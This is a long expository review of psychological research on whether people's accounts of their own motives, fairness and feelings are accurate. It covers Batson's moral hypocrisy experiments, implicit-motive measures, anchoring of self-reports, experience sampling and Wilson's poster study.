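This shows that people's explanations were consistent with their choices, but not that the explanations were true. Participants wrote them after choosing, so even a reason they had just invented would probably have fitted the choice. The coding was also generous, since the model typically found seven reasons per answer, although the typical answer was only 27 words long.

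Fuławka and colleagues therefore tested whether the reasons could predict choices left out of the analysis. Predictions based on reasons from the written answers were as accurate as those based on reasons inferred from choices alone, or slightly more accurate, and they used fewer reasons. The researchers did best when they used the reasons that people in general had given for a particular pair of lotteries, correctly predicting 76% of the new choices. When they used only the reasons that the same person had given for other lotteries, they predicted 65%, no better than when they pooled everyone's reasons across all the lotteries. So the written answers contained useful information about how people respond to a given problem, but little that was particular to the person writing. Outsiders who read the same lottery problems might have suggested many of the same reasons, but the researchers did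 not ask any.

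## Comparing stated motives with conduct

Someone who says she tried to be fair has more reason to flatter herself than someone explaining a choice between homes. To check claims like hers, researchers have given people a chance to be unfair and watched what they did. Other researchers doubt that people can report their lasting motives at all, and instead infer those motives from stories people write.

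### Taking the better task

In the 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues at the University of Kansas began experiments in which people divided two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One task offered rewards, while the other was dull and offered none. *In a Very Different Voice* (1997) describes 20 people who made the decision without any mention of morality. Sixteen gave themselves the better task, but only one said afterwards that this was moral, so few of them mistook their selfish choice for a moral one.

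The researchers then suggested a fair method to another 20 people, who could flip a coin in private if they wished. Ten did so, and nine of the ten gave themselves the better task. Across the series, about 85% to 90% of people who flipped the coin got the better task. They also rated their decision as more moral, and felt less guilty about it, than people who took the better task without flipping.

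Someone who flips an ordinary coin to assign tasks can decide after seeing heads that heads meant "me". In *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) ruled this out by labelling the sides to show who would get which task. People who flipped the coin still took the better task far more often than chance would predict. The bias disappeared only when the researchers seated people in front of a mirror to make them more aware of themselves. Those who flipped the coin then took the better task about half the time.

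The mirror did not always make people fairer. In a further study, the researchers did not draw attention to the relevant moral standard before people acted, and greater self-awareness backfired. People seemed to adjust their standard to suit their behaviour, whereas the mirror had earlier led them to adjust their behaviour to suit the standard.

### What a departure from 50% shows

If all ten people had obeyed the coin, at least nine of them would have won the better task only about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024). It is therefore very likely that somebody ignored the result. A simple model gives an idea of how many did:

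- Half of the people who flip the coin win, and all the winners keep the better task.
- A proportion q of the losers take it anyway.
- The proportion who end up with the better task is therefore 0.5 + 0.5q.
- If this equals 0.9, q is 0.8.

On this estimate, five of the ten people won, and four of the five losers cheated. More than half of the nine people who took the better task had probably won it honestly, but the experimenters could not tell which ones, because only the person flipping the coin saw it land. The estimate is also uncertain because the group was so small. Seven of the ten could have won by luck, in which case only two cheated.

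Like the finding that certain word pairs made students more likely to name Tide, this result is about the group. It does not show that any one person's explanation was false, so a participant who said "I let the coin decide" may have been telling the truth.

The excess over 50% also doesn't show why people flipped the coin. Some may have wanted only to look fair from the start. Others may have sincerely meant to obey the coin and given in to temptation when they lost, in which case "I wanted to be fair" was true when they flipped it. In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) concludes that the experiments give little evidence of a real wish to be moral and considerable evidence of moral hypocrisy, which he defines as wanting to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires.

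One result from 1997 supports him. When people could let the experimenter assign the tasks impartially, they were significantly more likely to accept the assignment if they already knew it gave them the better task. But this result also concerns a group, and some people may have accepted the assignment because they trusted the experimenter.

### Self-deception or plain dishonesty

Batson's group thinks that moral hypocrisy works fully only if people deceive themselves. They proposed that a person could either misperceive her behaviour as fair or avoid comparing it with her moral standards. The labelled coin makes misperception difficult, so they concluded that people mostly avoid the comparison. On this account, the mirror works because it forces people to compare their behaviour with their standards.

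The high moral ratings could come from the honest winners, in which case they would not be evidence of self-deception. Suppose that five honest winners rate their behaviour at 8 on a nine-point scale, while four cheats rate theirs at 3, the same as people who never flipped the coin. The average for the nine is (5 × 8 + 4 × 3) / 9, or 5.8, which is well above 3 even though none of the cheats thinks she behaved well. Batson, Thompson and Chen tested this explanation in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* (2002) and found no support for it. In another study, they found no support for the idea that people falsified the result because they were not thinking enough about social standards.

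Even if the cheats gave themselves high ratings, they may not have believed them. A person willing to misreport a coin flip might also misreport how moral she feels. The mirror's effect doesn't show whether they believed their ratings either, because a mirror could also make people who cheat deliberately too uncomfortable to do so.

*Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* describes three studies, with 256 participants, that favour dishonesty over self-deception as the explanation for hypocrisy. The researchers used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. Participants said one thing and did another, and they chose differently when their decisions affected real payoffs. In the third study, they were willing to let an apparently fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result. If they had been fooling themselves about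 their fairness, they should not have cared so much whether they could cheat. In the other two studies, hypocrisy was associated with valuing conformity, which the researchers took as a sign of wanting to look moral to others.

People made this choice before the flip, so it is better evidence of what they knew than the moral ratings are. It also makes it less likely that most of them sincerely meant to obey the coin and then gave in. But the evidence comes from a different game, and someone can prefer a procedure that leaves her some discretion without admitting to herself why.

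The two explanations also overlap. A person who loses the toss of a labelled coin almost certainly knows that she has lost, but she could still avoid thinking about what it means to ignore the result, or decide that the coin was never binding. Batson's experiments give good evidence that people make misleading claims about their own fairness, and weaker evidence that they believe those claims. The bias blind spot is a better candidate for a sincere error, since people can miss a bias in their judgement more easily than the result of a coin toss.

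### Motives scored from stories

The coin experiments test a claim about one decision. People also describe motives that are supposed to last for years, such as wanting close friendships or wanting to excel at work. In the 1950s, the psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues developed a way to measure such motives from stories people write, without asking them what they want. A recurring preference for certain rewards, inferred in this way, is called an implicit motive.

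Researchers usually study three motives. The achievement motive is a capacity for getting pleasure from mastering challenging tasks. People with a strong affiliation motive get pleasure from close, friendly relationships, and those with a strong power motive from having an impact on others. The usual measure, called the Picture Story Exercise, works as follows:

1. A person looks at several pictures of social situations and writes an imaginative story about each.
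2. Trained coders read the stories and count the passages that fit the definition of each motive.
3. The person's scores show how often each kind of passage occurs.

For example, in a story about a picture of two women in a laboratory, a coder could score "she is determined to find a better method than anyone has used before" for achievement, "she hopes her colleague will forgive her for missing the party" for affiliation, and "she persuades the director to take her side" for power.

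The scoring rules come from experiments in which researchers aroused a motive in some people and looked at how their stories changed. A theme that became more common after researchers aroused people's wish for achievement, for instance, could count as a sign of the achievement motive. This gives the measure an empirical basis that many questionnaires lack, because questionnaire writers usually start with their own ideas about what a motive involves. But the experiments only show that a temporary state can change people's stories, so further evidence is needed to show that differences between people's stories reflect lasting differences in what they want.

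Thrash and Elliot (2002) note that both stated and implicit motives are thought to energise and direct behaviour. McClelland and his colleagues argued that the two are nonetheless independent and affect different kinds of conduct. According to *Realization of affiliation goals, interpersonal identity development, and well-being* (2024), stated motives predict what people do when they deliberately choose actions that fit their view of themselves. People learn these motives partly through what their parents tell them. On this theory, implicit motives develop mainly through reward and punishment in early childhood, before children master language. *Motivational Incongruence and Well-Being at the Workplace* links implicit motives to things people do on their own initiative, when an opportunity arises, because of how doing them feels.

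Suppose the woman who turned down the job says she values time with her family above her career. Her stated motive should predict whether she ticks "part-time" on a form asking about her preferred hours. If her stories are full of people trying to excel, she may still find herself working late into the evening on a difficult problem when nobody has asked her to. On McClelland's theory, she could have both motives, so acting on one would not show that the other was false.

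### How far the two measures agree

Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 167 correlations between picture-story scores and self-reports from 56 separate samples totaling 6,151 people. The table compares the simple average of the correlations with an estimate that gives more weight to larger studies and corrects for measurement error.

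| Motive | Simple average | Corrected estimate | 95% confidence interval for the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Achievement | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Affiliation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Power | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.13 |

Even using the corrected overall correlation, the two measures share only 1.7% of their variation. How strongly someone says she wants to achieve barely predicts how often achievement will appear in her stories. The relationship was no stronger in samples of older people, so the two do not seem to become more consistent simply with age.

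Köllner and Schultheiss expected the correlation to be lowest for power, because people may not want to admit that they enjoy influencing others. The estimate for power was the lowest, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

Correlations in the individual studies ranged from −0.21 to 0.61. Older studies tended to report higher correlations, and by about 2000 the expected correlation was no longer distinguishable from zero. Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that early researchers wanted to replace the slow story method with questionnaires, and tended to publish studies in which the two agreed. If so, the true overlap is even smaller than the table shows. But after McClelland's theory became influential in the 1980s, researchers in the field expected low correlations, which could have biased publication the other way. Köllner and Schultheiss think this is unlikely,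 since an unexpectedly high correlation would also have been interesting enough to publish.

### Weak measures and mismatched questions

A low correlation does not by itself show that people are ignorant of their motives. Two poor measures of the same motive would also disagree. Random error lowers a correlation according to the formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

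A reliability of 1 means that a measure contains no random error. Köllner and Schultheiss estimated an average reliability of 0.86 for the story scores and 0.75 for the questionnaires. A true correlation of 0.5 would then produce an observed correlation of 0.5 × √(0.86 × 0.75), or about 0.40. A few studies found correlations about this high or higher, but the average was far lower, too low for random error of this size to explain.

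The figure for the stories is probably too high, because it mostly measures how well two coders agreed about the same story. Coders could agree perfectly about a story that its author might not have written on another day. Köllner and Schultheiss also had usable figures for only about a third of the correlations and had to estimate the rest, which they acknowledge is a weakness.

The average correlation, weighted by sample size and not corrected for measurement error, was 0.095. If the true reliability of the stories were as low as 0.3, dividing this by √(0.3 × 0.75) would give a corrected correlation of about 0.20, which is still weak. Unreliable stories could therefore hide some agreement between the measures, but they would have to be extremely unreliable to hide a lot.

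The measures also cover different things. People answering a questionnaire might report whether they generally enjoy being with friends, whereas people shown a picture of a particular situation write about what they imagine happening. They might know their motives quite well and still give answers that don't match, because the questions are different. To test this, some researchers wrote questionnaire items to match the categories that coders use, and others went further and asked the questions about the same pictures. An early study of this kind found somewhat better agreement, but Köllner and Schultheiss report that later ones did not. Schultheiss worked on some of the later studies and is a leading defender of the theory, so more tests by researchers who doubt it would be useful.

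*Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* reanalyzed three studies of 309 participants in the United States and Germany, who had written stories, completed questionnaires about their motives and described their personal goals. Their goals were positively related to their stated motives, but neither was closely related to the implicit motives measured through their stories. The questionnaires and goal descriptions agreed despite their different formats, so differences in format do not always prevent measures from agreeing. However, both were self-reports, and people could have kept them consistent by relying on the same picture of themselves.

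The disagreement is still hard to interpret. If McClelland is right that the two methods measure different kinds of motive, someone who says she values achievement may be reporting her values correctly, whatever her stories contain. She would be wrong only if she took those values to be a full account of what she enjoys and what she will do when left to herself. To show that she is wrong about that, researchers need to show that her stories predict such conduct when her own account does not. A low correlation between the stories and the account is not enough. Köllner and Schultheiss call for a systematic review of which behaviour each measure predicts. At the time, such a review existed only for achievement.

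### Mindfulness and the affiliation motive

People may find goals unrewarding if they pursue ones that don't suit their implicit motives. Strick and Papies (2017), in *A Brief Mindfulness Exercise Promotes the Correspondence Between the Implicit Affiliation Motive and Goal Setting*, tested whether a short mindfulness exercise could help people set goals that better match these motives. They reasoned that the exercise might make people more sensitive to inner signals of what they prefer, such as slight pleasure at the thought of seeing friends.

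The experiment took three sessions. In the first, participants completed a measure of their implicit affiliation motive. In the second, half did a mindfulness exercise and half did a control task, and then everyone rated their motivation to pursue various goals, some of which involved closeness to other people. In the third, the groups swapped tasks and rated goals again. People with a stronger implicit affiliation motive were more inclined to choose affiliation goals after the mindfulness exercise, but the motive did not predict their preference after the control task. The order of the tasks made no difference.

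Because the same people did both tasks, differences in personality can't explain the result, as they could in comparisons between meditators and other people, such as the one in the photograph-swap study. But the exercise may have changed which goals appealed to people without giving them any knowledge of their motives. Nobody asked them to judge how strong their affiliation motive was. The result also concerns what they wanted immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show that they later spent more time with friends or enjoyed that time more.

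Other evidence on mindfulness and motives is mixed. *Dispositional Mindfulness Is Associated with Power Motive-Congruence* (Schattke, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 190 people and found that those who described themselves as more mindful had closer agreement between their implicit and stated power motives. The study measured everything at one time, so it can't show whether mindfulness produced the agreement.

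*Mindfully missing myself* (2024) suggests that mindfulness, which can help some people notice what they prefer, may leave others less able to tell their own goals from someone else's. In one of its experiments, 108 participants did either a mindfulness exercise or a reading task and later tried to remember which goals they had chosen themselves and which the experimenters had recommended. The researchers treated it as a healthy sign if the recommended goals that people mistook for their own were mostly rewarding in themselves, and as a sign of alienation if the kind of goal made no difference. By this measure, mindfulness increased alienation among people who are poor at managing their own emotions and actions.

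### When people remember their own conduct

Wilson and Dunn think that greater awareness of nonconscious motives is generally beneficial, and in *Self-knowledge* they suggest that people watch their own behaviour. But people who do this usually have to rely on their memory of what they did, which is another self-report. The woman who says she values time at home might support this by recalling that she spends most evenings there. If her belief about her motives has shaped that memory, the two will agree even if both are wrong.

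People can misjudge even what they did a moment ago. Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015), in *What have I just done?*, had people complete simple tasks and then estimate how much they had done. The researchers first asked some of them whether the true number was more or less than a particular figure, called an anchor. The table gives average estimates, with the anchors in brackets.

| Task | True number | After a low anchor | Without an anchor | After a high anchor |
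|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams received | 20 | 17.8 (10) | 19.9 | 22.5 (30) |
| Sums solved correctly | 22 | 16.5 (11) | 15.9 | 29.2 (33) |
| Stairs climbed | 23 | 19.9 (11) | 23.2 | 28.0 (35) |
| Mazes completed | 18 | 13.0 (9) | 16.1 | 18.6 (27) |

The people climbing stairs answered as soon as they had closed the door at the top, so they had almost no time to forget. Some participants may have treated the anchor as a hint from the experimenter, so Cheek and colleagues repeated the experiments on sums and stairs with absurd anchors, including negative numbers, which could not have been useful hints. The estimates still shifted, but for the sums the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included participants they had excluded for wrong answers or inattention.

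The maze experiment also had an observer control. One member of each pair solved the mazes while the other watched, and then both estimated how many the solver had completed. The anchors influenced the two groups about equally, so Cheek and colleagues found no sign that solving the mazes protected people from the anchors' influence. With just over 30 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the solvers. Observers could also see everything they needed to make the estimate, since counting completed mazes requires no knowledge of anyone's thoughts.

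These tasks tested people's memory for numbers they had no reason to track, and nobody asked about their motives. People probably remember a decision to leave a job better than a flight of stairs. But researchers who study motives often ask about frequent, unremarkable behaviour, such as how often someone sees friends or works late, where similar errors seem likely. Cheek and colleagues describe an older study in which people's current marijuana use appeared to influence how much they remembered using more than two years earlier. In another, people reported having tried fewer headache remedies when the question ended with "1? 2? 3?" than when it ended with "1? 5? 10?"

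A researcher who wants to compare a stated motive with conduct therefore needs a record made at the time. In Batson's experiments, the researchers knew who took the better task, but they had to rely on people's word for how the coin had landed. Asking the woman's friend how often she stays at home would not be enough if the friend answered the same leading question from memory. A calendar or a record of her working hours would be a better check, although it still would not show whether she stayed at home for her family's sake or because she disliked her colleagues.

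## Reports of present feelings

A calendar can show where the woman who turned down the job spends her evenings, but there is no similar record to check when she says she feels relieved. Nisbett and Wilson mostly didn't question such reports, because their doubts were about people's explanations of why they feel as they do. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) challenges them, arguing that most people make large and lasting mistakes about their current conscious experience, even when they are calm and reflect carefully.

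### What an emotion feels like

Schwitzgebel asks readers to recall something that still annoys them, until they are sure they feel some emotion, and then to describe the feeling. Is it entirely bodily, as William James seems to have thought? Does it have a location, such as the chest or the head? Do angry people ever literally see red? Does joy always feel the same at its core, or is it sometimes a thrill and sometimes a sense of expansion? These questions are as basic as how many wheels a car has, but most people hesitate over them, and researchers who study emotion give conflicting answers.

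If one person says that anger is wholly bodily and another says it isn't, either their anger differs or at least one of them is wrong. Schwitzgebel doubts that experience differs so much between people whose bodies and behaviour are so alike. He points out that feet come in many shapes but share the same basic design. He concludes that many people must be wrong, and his argument doesn't depend on which ones. He counts hesitation as a failure too, because a method that gives no answer is as unreliable as one that gives a false answer.

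Schwitzgebel's comparison with feet is the weakest step in his argument. He says he would reconsider if people who described their experience differently also differed in physiology or in what they could do. Research on aphantasia has since found such differences for mental imagery, including in how people's pupils respond. Emotional experience might vary as much, although nobody has shown this in the same way.

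His questions are also mostly about what an emotion is like. The woman could be right that she feels relief without knowing whether the relief is in her chest. Schwitzgebel uses an argument at home to show that people can be wrong about whether they have an emotion at all. His wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger, finds none and says he isn't angry. He thinks he is usually wrong on these occasions, because his wife reads his face better than he introspects.

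Schwitzgebel's face may be good evidence that he was angry, but it is weaker evidence that he felt angry. He might have been angry without any conscious feeling, or he might have felt something and called it tiredness. Schwitzgebel thinks people must sometimes overlook a feeling they have. He admits he would like to see himself as a man who doesn't get angry about dishes, which makes his case a poor test of introspection under ideal conditions. But people nearly always have a similar stake in their emotions, so ideal conditions may be rare.

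### Whether the trouble is only words

Schwitzgebel argues against the reply that people know perfectly well what they feel and lack only the words for it. He says the feeling itself seems unclear, unlike the shade of an orange car, which is in plain view even when someone struggles to name it exactly. He also thinks that anyone who blames language has to explain why people lack words for feelings in particular.

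A plausible explanation is that people learn to use the same word for different experiences. A parent can teach a child the word "orange" by pointing at something they both see, but nobody can point at a child's feeling. In *Describing Inner Experience* (Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel, 2007), Russell Hurlburt says that people often tell him they were "thinking" at a particular moment. When he questions them, some turn out to mean that they were talking to themselves silently, others that they were seeing a mental image, and a few that they had a sensation in the heart or stomach and no thoughts at all. "Angry" is at least as ambiguous, since it can describe a feeling, a way of behaving or a grudge that lasts all day. Schwitzgebel's wife could therefore have been right that he was angry even if he was also right that he felt no anger.

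Schwitzgebel's best example of an error that isn't just verbal comes from vision. Most people he asks say they see a fairly wide area clearly at any one moment, perhaps a square foot of the desk. But people can make out fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Someone who stares straight ahead and slowly brings a playing card in from the side has to move it almost to the centre before she can tell a jack from a queen. This tests what she can see, not what her experience is like. But after practising attending to things they aren't looking at directly, most of the people he has spoken to decide their first description was wrong. They mean the same thing by their words as before, but have changed their minds about the experience.

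These were informal conversations with someone who had a view to defend, and reports of relief can't be checked with a playing card. But the conversations suggest a way to test the reply that the main problem is vague language. If it is, patiently asking people what they mean should clear up most of the confusion.

### Random beeps and repeated interviews

Hurlburt's beeper method, which he also used to study wordless thinking, relies on this kind of questioning. He calls it descriptive experience sampling. Heavey, Hurlburt and Lefforge (2012), in *Toward a Phenomenology of Feelings*, explain the rules that are meant to keep the reports accurate:

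- The participant describes only the last undisturbed moment before each beep.
- The interviewer's questions are all versions of one: what, if anything, was she experiencing just then?
- The interviewer doesn't ask for causes. If she starts to explain herself or say what she is usually like, the interviewer brings her back to the moment.
- She repeats the process over several days, typically with six beeps a day, and gets better at separating what she experienced from what she assumed.

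The words "if anything" allow her to say that she was experiencing nothing. The random beep also stops her from choosing a moment that fits her picture of herself. In the guided interviews about swapped photographs, by contrast, the researchers chose the moment, and the students had made no notes at the time. Kane and colleagues treat Hurlburt's method as a useful standard for judging other ways of sampling thoughts, but note that objective evidence can't corroborate most of the reports.

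Participants describe feelings very differently. One woman felt sad while reading about a Civil War battle but had no bodily sensation. Another, writing to a friend who was moving away, felt sadness as a dull ache around her heart and stomach. A third felt excitement as a bubbly sphere in her stomach, slightly larger than a tennis ball and spinning anticlockwise. If these reports are right, Schwitzgebel's question of whether emotion is bodily has no single answer, and people who disagree about it may each be describing themselves correctly.

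Participants also often report no feeling. In a 2008 study by Heavey and Hurlburt, feelings occurred in only 26% of the sampled moments. Some participants had feelings in nearly every sample, and others in almost none. The psychologist David Watson, by contrast, had written that people are always in some kind of mood.

The 26% figure may depend on how the interviewers asked. Many of Hurlburt's participants deny having had any visual experience at the beep, even with their eyes open, because they were absorbed in something else. When Schwitzgebel tried beeping a few people who knew in advance that he would ask about visual experience, they reported it in the vast majority of samples. They may have remembered something that others forget within seconds, or the question may have made them look. Estimates of inner speech also vary with the method. According to the review *Inner Speech*, students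 who filled in a short questionnaire after each beep reported it in about three-quarters of samples, compared with 20% to 25% under Hurlburt's method. Both figures rely on beeps and prompt reports, so unless the participants were very different, at least one of the methods must be misleading about how often people talk to themselves.

### Melanie's first beep

Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel met at a conference where they gave opposing papers on introspection. To make progress, they recruited a woman they call Melanie, who had no part in the dispute, and interviewed her together.

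Before her first beep, Melanie had been unpacking a chair from her university. It had a family tree taped underneath, on which she could record who would own the chair after her. She said that at the beep she was thinking how funny it was to plan who would inherit a chair she had only just received. She heard this in an inner voice that was smoother and lower than her own. A rosy-yellow glow in her head went with the humour of the thought. She didn't notice that she was smiling until after the beep.

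Her description of the glow became more definite as the interview went on. Hurlburt asked whether she meant a real colour or a metaphor, and she said a bit of both. She then agreed that it was a kind of light, the same colour throughout, and eventually said she could see it in every direction, including behind her. Schwitzgebel asked how it fitted into the eyes' limited field of view. Hurlburt objected that the question might lead her to assume that inner experience follows the rules of ordinary vision.

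Schwitzgebel suspected that Melanie had mistaken her own metaphor for a literal experience of colour, because hardly any philosophers or psychologists describe emotions as literally coloured, and people often use colour words for feelings they find hard to describe. Hurlburt replied that other participants had convinced him, under careful questioning, that they really saw red when angry. But he didn't accept everything Melanie said. She had first given the words in her head as "who was to inherit", when the situation called for "is", and he took this as a sign that she probably wasn't reporting exactly what she had experienced. He also ignored her remark that she hears the same inner voice whenever she thinks, which her later samples undermined. He warned that much of a first day's report may be untrue.

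Hurlburt, the optimist, and Schwitzgebel, the pessimist, agreed about more than those labels suggest. Schwitzgebel tentatively accepted that Melanie had roughly the thought she reported, and felt amused, at some time close to the beep. He doubted what she said about the voice and the colour, and whether she had really not been seeing the papers in her hand. This is a reason to trust simple reports such as "I was amused" more than detailed descriptions of what the amusement was like.

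Even the simple report might involve some self-inference. Melanie said her amusement came before she noticed her smile, but she said so afterwards, when she already knew about the smile. Someone in the room who saw her reading the papers and smiling could also have guessed that she was amused.

The disagreement about colour would be hard to settle with more reports. Schwitzgebel proposed checking whether people in very different cultures also describe anger as red. If only speakers of English and German did, he would suspect they were repeating a figure of speech. Hurlburt said if careful interviews gave that result, he would accept that anger really looks different in different cultures. Titchener and the Würzburg psychologists had reached the same kind of deadlock.

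### What could check a report

Hurlburt and Heavey (2002) studied agreement between interviewers, which is one possible check on these reports. If two people question a participant separately and give the same account, they have probably understood what she means. Their agreement would help answer the worry about vague words, but it can't show that she is right. If Melanie mistook a metaphor for a colour, both interviewers would still record that she saw a rosy-yellow glow.

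Other people can also compare a report with the participant's expression and behaviour. Heavey and colleagues describe a man they call Barry, who leapt up, screamed at his colleagues and slammed the door. His beeper sounded between the scream and the slam. He said he had felt no anger, then or ever, and that his colleagues were simply idiots. He became visibly angry during the interview and again denied feeling angry. The researchers concluded that Barry doesn't experience anger, though his employer and his wife thought he had serious trouble controlling it.

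The psychologists John Lambie and Anthony Marcel considered similar cases, in which people show strong bodily and behavioural signs of anxiety but don't report any. Such people might have no feeling of anxiety, have one without being aware of it, or be aware of it but not recognise it as anxiety. Lambie and Marcel thought the first explanation unlikely. Heavey's group chose that explanation for Barry, partly because he seemed to be answering candidly. But a candid person can overlook a feeling, which is what Schwitzgebel thinks happens. Barry's colleagues could testify that he was angry, but they couldn't tell from what they saw which of the three explanations was right.

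Brain imaging might help because participants can't see the results and adjust their reports to fit. Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand*, tried it with five people. The participants first lay in a scanner and followed instructions to imagine various things, including saying particular words. They then practised descriptive experience sampling in everyday life for at least four days. After that, they returned to the scanner for nine 25-minute sessions, with four beeps in each, and described what they had been experiencing. This gave 180 samples in all. The interviewers didn't know what the scanner had recorded.

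Participants reported inner speech in 29% of these samples, often enough to compare it with the inner speech they had produced on request.

| Brain area | Inner speech on request | Spontaneous inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Left inferior frontal gyrus, which is associated with producing speech | More active | No significant effect |
| Heschl's gyrus, part of the area that first processes sound | Less active | More active |

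The researchers conclude that inner speech produced on instruction may be a poor guide to spontaneous inner speech. The results also give the interviews some support, because if people had been guessing about their inner speech, brain activity should have looked the same whether or not they reported it. However, the speech-production area showed no clear effect. Spontaneous inner speech may not rely on it much, the interviews may have misclassified some moments, or five people may have been too few to reveal the effect. *Inner experience in the scanner* (Kühn, Fernyhough and colleagues, 2014) had reported that this area was active when a single participant reported inner speech. That result came from only eight samples, and a later paper, *Can Inner Experience Be Apprehended in High Fidelity*, describes it as a bit of evidence that her reports were accurate.

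The study could not check reports of feelings because there were only three in 180 samples. Three participants reported one feeling each in the scanner, and the other two reported none. Lying still in a scanner may not be very emotional.

### Why the body doesn't settle which emotion it is

Even with more samples, feelings would be harder to check than inner speech. Researchers can find out which brain areas produce speech by studying people who are talking aloud. They can't observe relief in the same way, so they usually have to ask people what they feel to learn which bodily or brain activity goes with it. They could try to create a situation that produces relief, but people react differently to the same situation, as with the woman who was relieved to refuse a job that someone else would have been miserable to lose.

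Many bodily measures don't distinguish one emotion from another. Fear and excitement can both raise skin conductance, for example. Two of Heavey's participants described different emotions in similar terms. One felt excitement about seeing her boyfriend as a tingling in her torso and arms, while the other felt unease in class as a slight tingling throughout his body. A sensor might have detected a difference that these self-reports missed, but researchers would still need to know which pattern meant excitement and which meant unease.

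As with mental imagery, a pattern found in many people could eventually give researchers a reason to doubt one person's report. For emotions, that pattern would have to distinguish having an emotion from feeling it. Heavey's group describes a woman who had been angry with a friend all day but was absorbed in her calculus homework when the beeper sounded. Her anger came back at once, with the same heat around her heart. A perfect detector of anger might have registered it throughout the homework without showing whether she felt it.

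### Emotional self-knowledge as a skill

Stichter and Fridland (2025), in *Emotional Self-Knowledge*, agree that people make mistakes about their emotions, but think that people can get better at noticing what they feel with practice. On their account, emotions are bodily responses to how a situation affects a person's goals and concerns. For example, a person gets angry when something blocks her goal and afraid when something threatens her survival. Paying attention to her body can therefore help her identify an emotion, and the emotion can help her find out what matters to her. The woman might notice her shoulders drop as she sends the email refusing the job, realise that she is relieved, and conclude that she had been dreading the commute.

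Stichter and Fridland draw some of their evidence from people who describe their emotions in fine detail, saying that they feel ashamed or nervous rather than just bad. Such people tend to drink less when stressed and are less likely to retaliate aggressively when they think someone has hurt them. People who make few distinctions are more likely to have depression, social anxiety or an eating disorder. These results describe a single correlation, although Stichter and Fridland present it as two findings, that greater self-knowledge goes with better health and that less self-knowledge goes with worse health. Poor health could also be the cause rather than the effect, since depression might make feelings harder to tell apart.

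Using more specific words for feelings does not guarantee greater accuracy. Suppose two people each have ten unpleasant evenings. One says "I feel bad" every time and is always right. The other says he feels angry, ashamed or afraid, and chooses the right word on six evenings. He tells his listener more but is wrong four times. His specific words might still help him if calling a feeling anger prompts him to settle a quarrel, even when he was mainly afraid. Better health would therefore be weak evidence that his labels are correct.

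Stichter and Fridland also cite a 2017 study in which people became more aware of their emotions after training in body awareness. This is better evidence that practice has an effect, but whether it shows an improvement in accuracy depends on how the researchers measured awareness. If they asked people how well they knew their own feelings, the training may have improved only people's opinion of their self-knowledge. Tests of whether people can sense their own heartbeat can be checked against a physical measurement, but sensing one's pulse is different from knowing whether one is ashamed or afraid.

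Heavey and colleagues also call feeling a skill, but they mean that people learn to *have* feelings as well as to notice them. One participant, an 11-year-old girl, lay on her bed repeating "I'm sad" after a favourite television character had died. She told the interviewers that her voice had sounded sad but she had not felt sad. Heavey's group tentatively suggests that children first learn to recognise emotions in other people, then to recognise their own from outward signs such as tone of voice, and only later to feel them. That would make self-inference an early stage in learning to feel. The evidence is a handful of cases, and the interviewers could not tell whether the girl had felt a faint sadness without noticing it.

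Stichter and Fridland also speculate that becoming more skilled changes what people's emotions are like, which would make the effect of training hard to interpret. If Barry took a course in emotional awareness and began to report anger, he might have learned to notice a feeling he had always had, or started to feel anger for the first time. In the second case, his earlier denials would have been correct.

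## Explaining and predicting one's feelings

People usually try to explain their feelings as well as notice them, and they make choices that depend on how they expect to feel later. Researchers can compare these explanations and forecasts with later events, which is easier than checking the feeling itself. Wilson spent much of his career after 1977 studying both. He came to think that explaining a feeling can do harm both by producing a wrong explanation and by changing what people say they feel.

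### Giving reasons for liking a poster

*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) tested this with 43 women at the University of Virginia and five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh. The other three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break".

1. About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The rest wrote about their choice of subject, university and career.
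2. All the women privately rated the posters.
3. The experimenter said the study was over and offered each woman a poster as a surprise gift. She left the room while they chose.
4. About three and a half weeks later, a different experimenter telephoned. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would accept for it.

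The table gives satisfaction as a standardised score, on which 0 is the average for everyone.

| | Women who gave reasons | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the art posters, out of 9 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters, out of 9 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Chose an art poster | 64% | 95% |
| Later satisfaction with the chosen poster | −0.26 | 0.26 |

Before choosing, the women who gave reasons rated the poster they went on to pick as highly as the comparison group rated theirs, and they distinguished between the posters about as sharply. So they didn't knowingly settle for a poster they disliked, and their disappointment seems to have come later.

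Wilson and colleagues think the women wrote down whatever was easiest to put into words. Most people can say what is funny about a cat on a rope, but may struggle to say what is good about a Monet. On average, the women gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each art poster. They then seem to have adopted the opinion their reasons implied, since each woman's ratings correlated with the balance of her reasons at 0.93 on average. At home they presumably no longer analysed the poster every time they saw it, and their usual taste returned.

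A summary of Wilson's research grant on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes the same mechanism more generally. Analysing reasons brings people's thoughts about something to the front of their minds and widens the gap between those thoughts and their feelings. They then base what they say on the thoughts, while their behaviour still depends more on their feelings.

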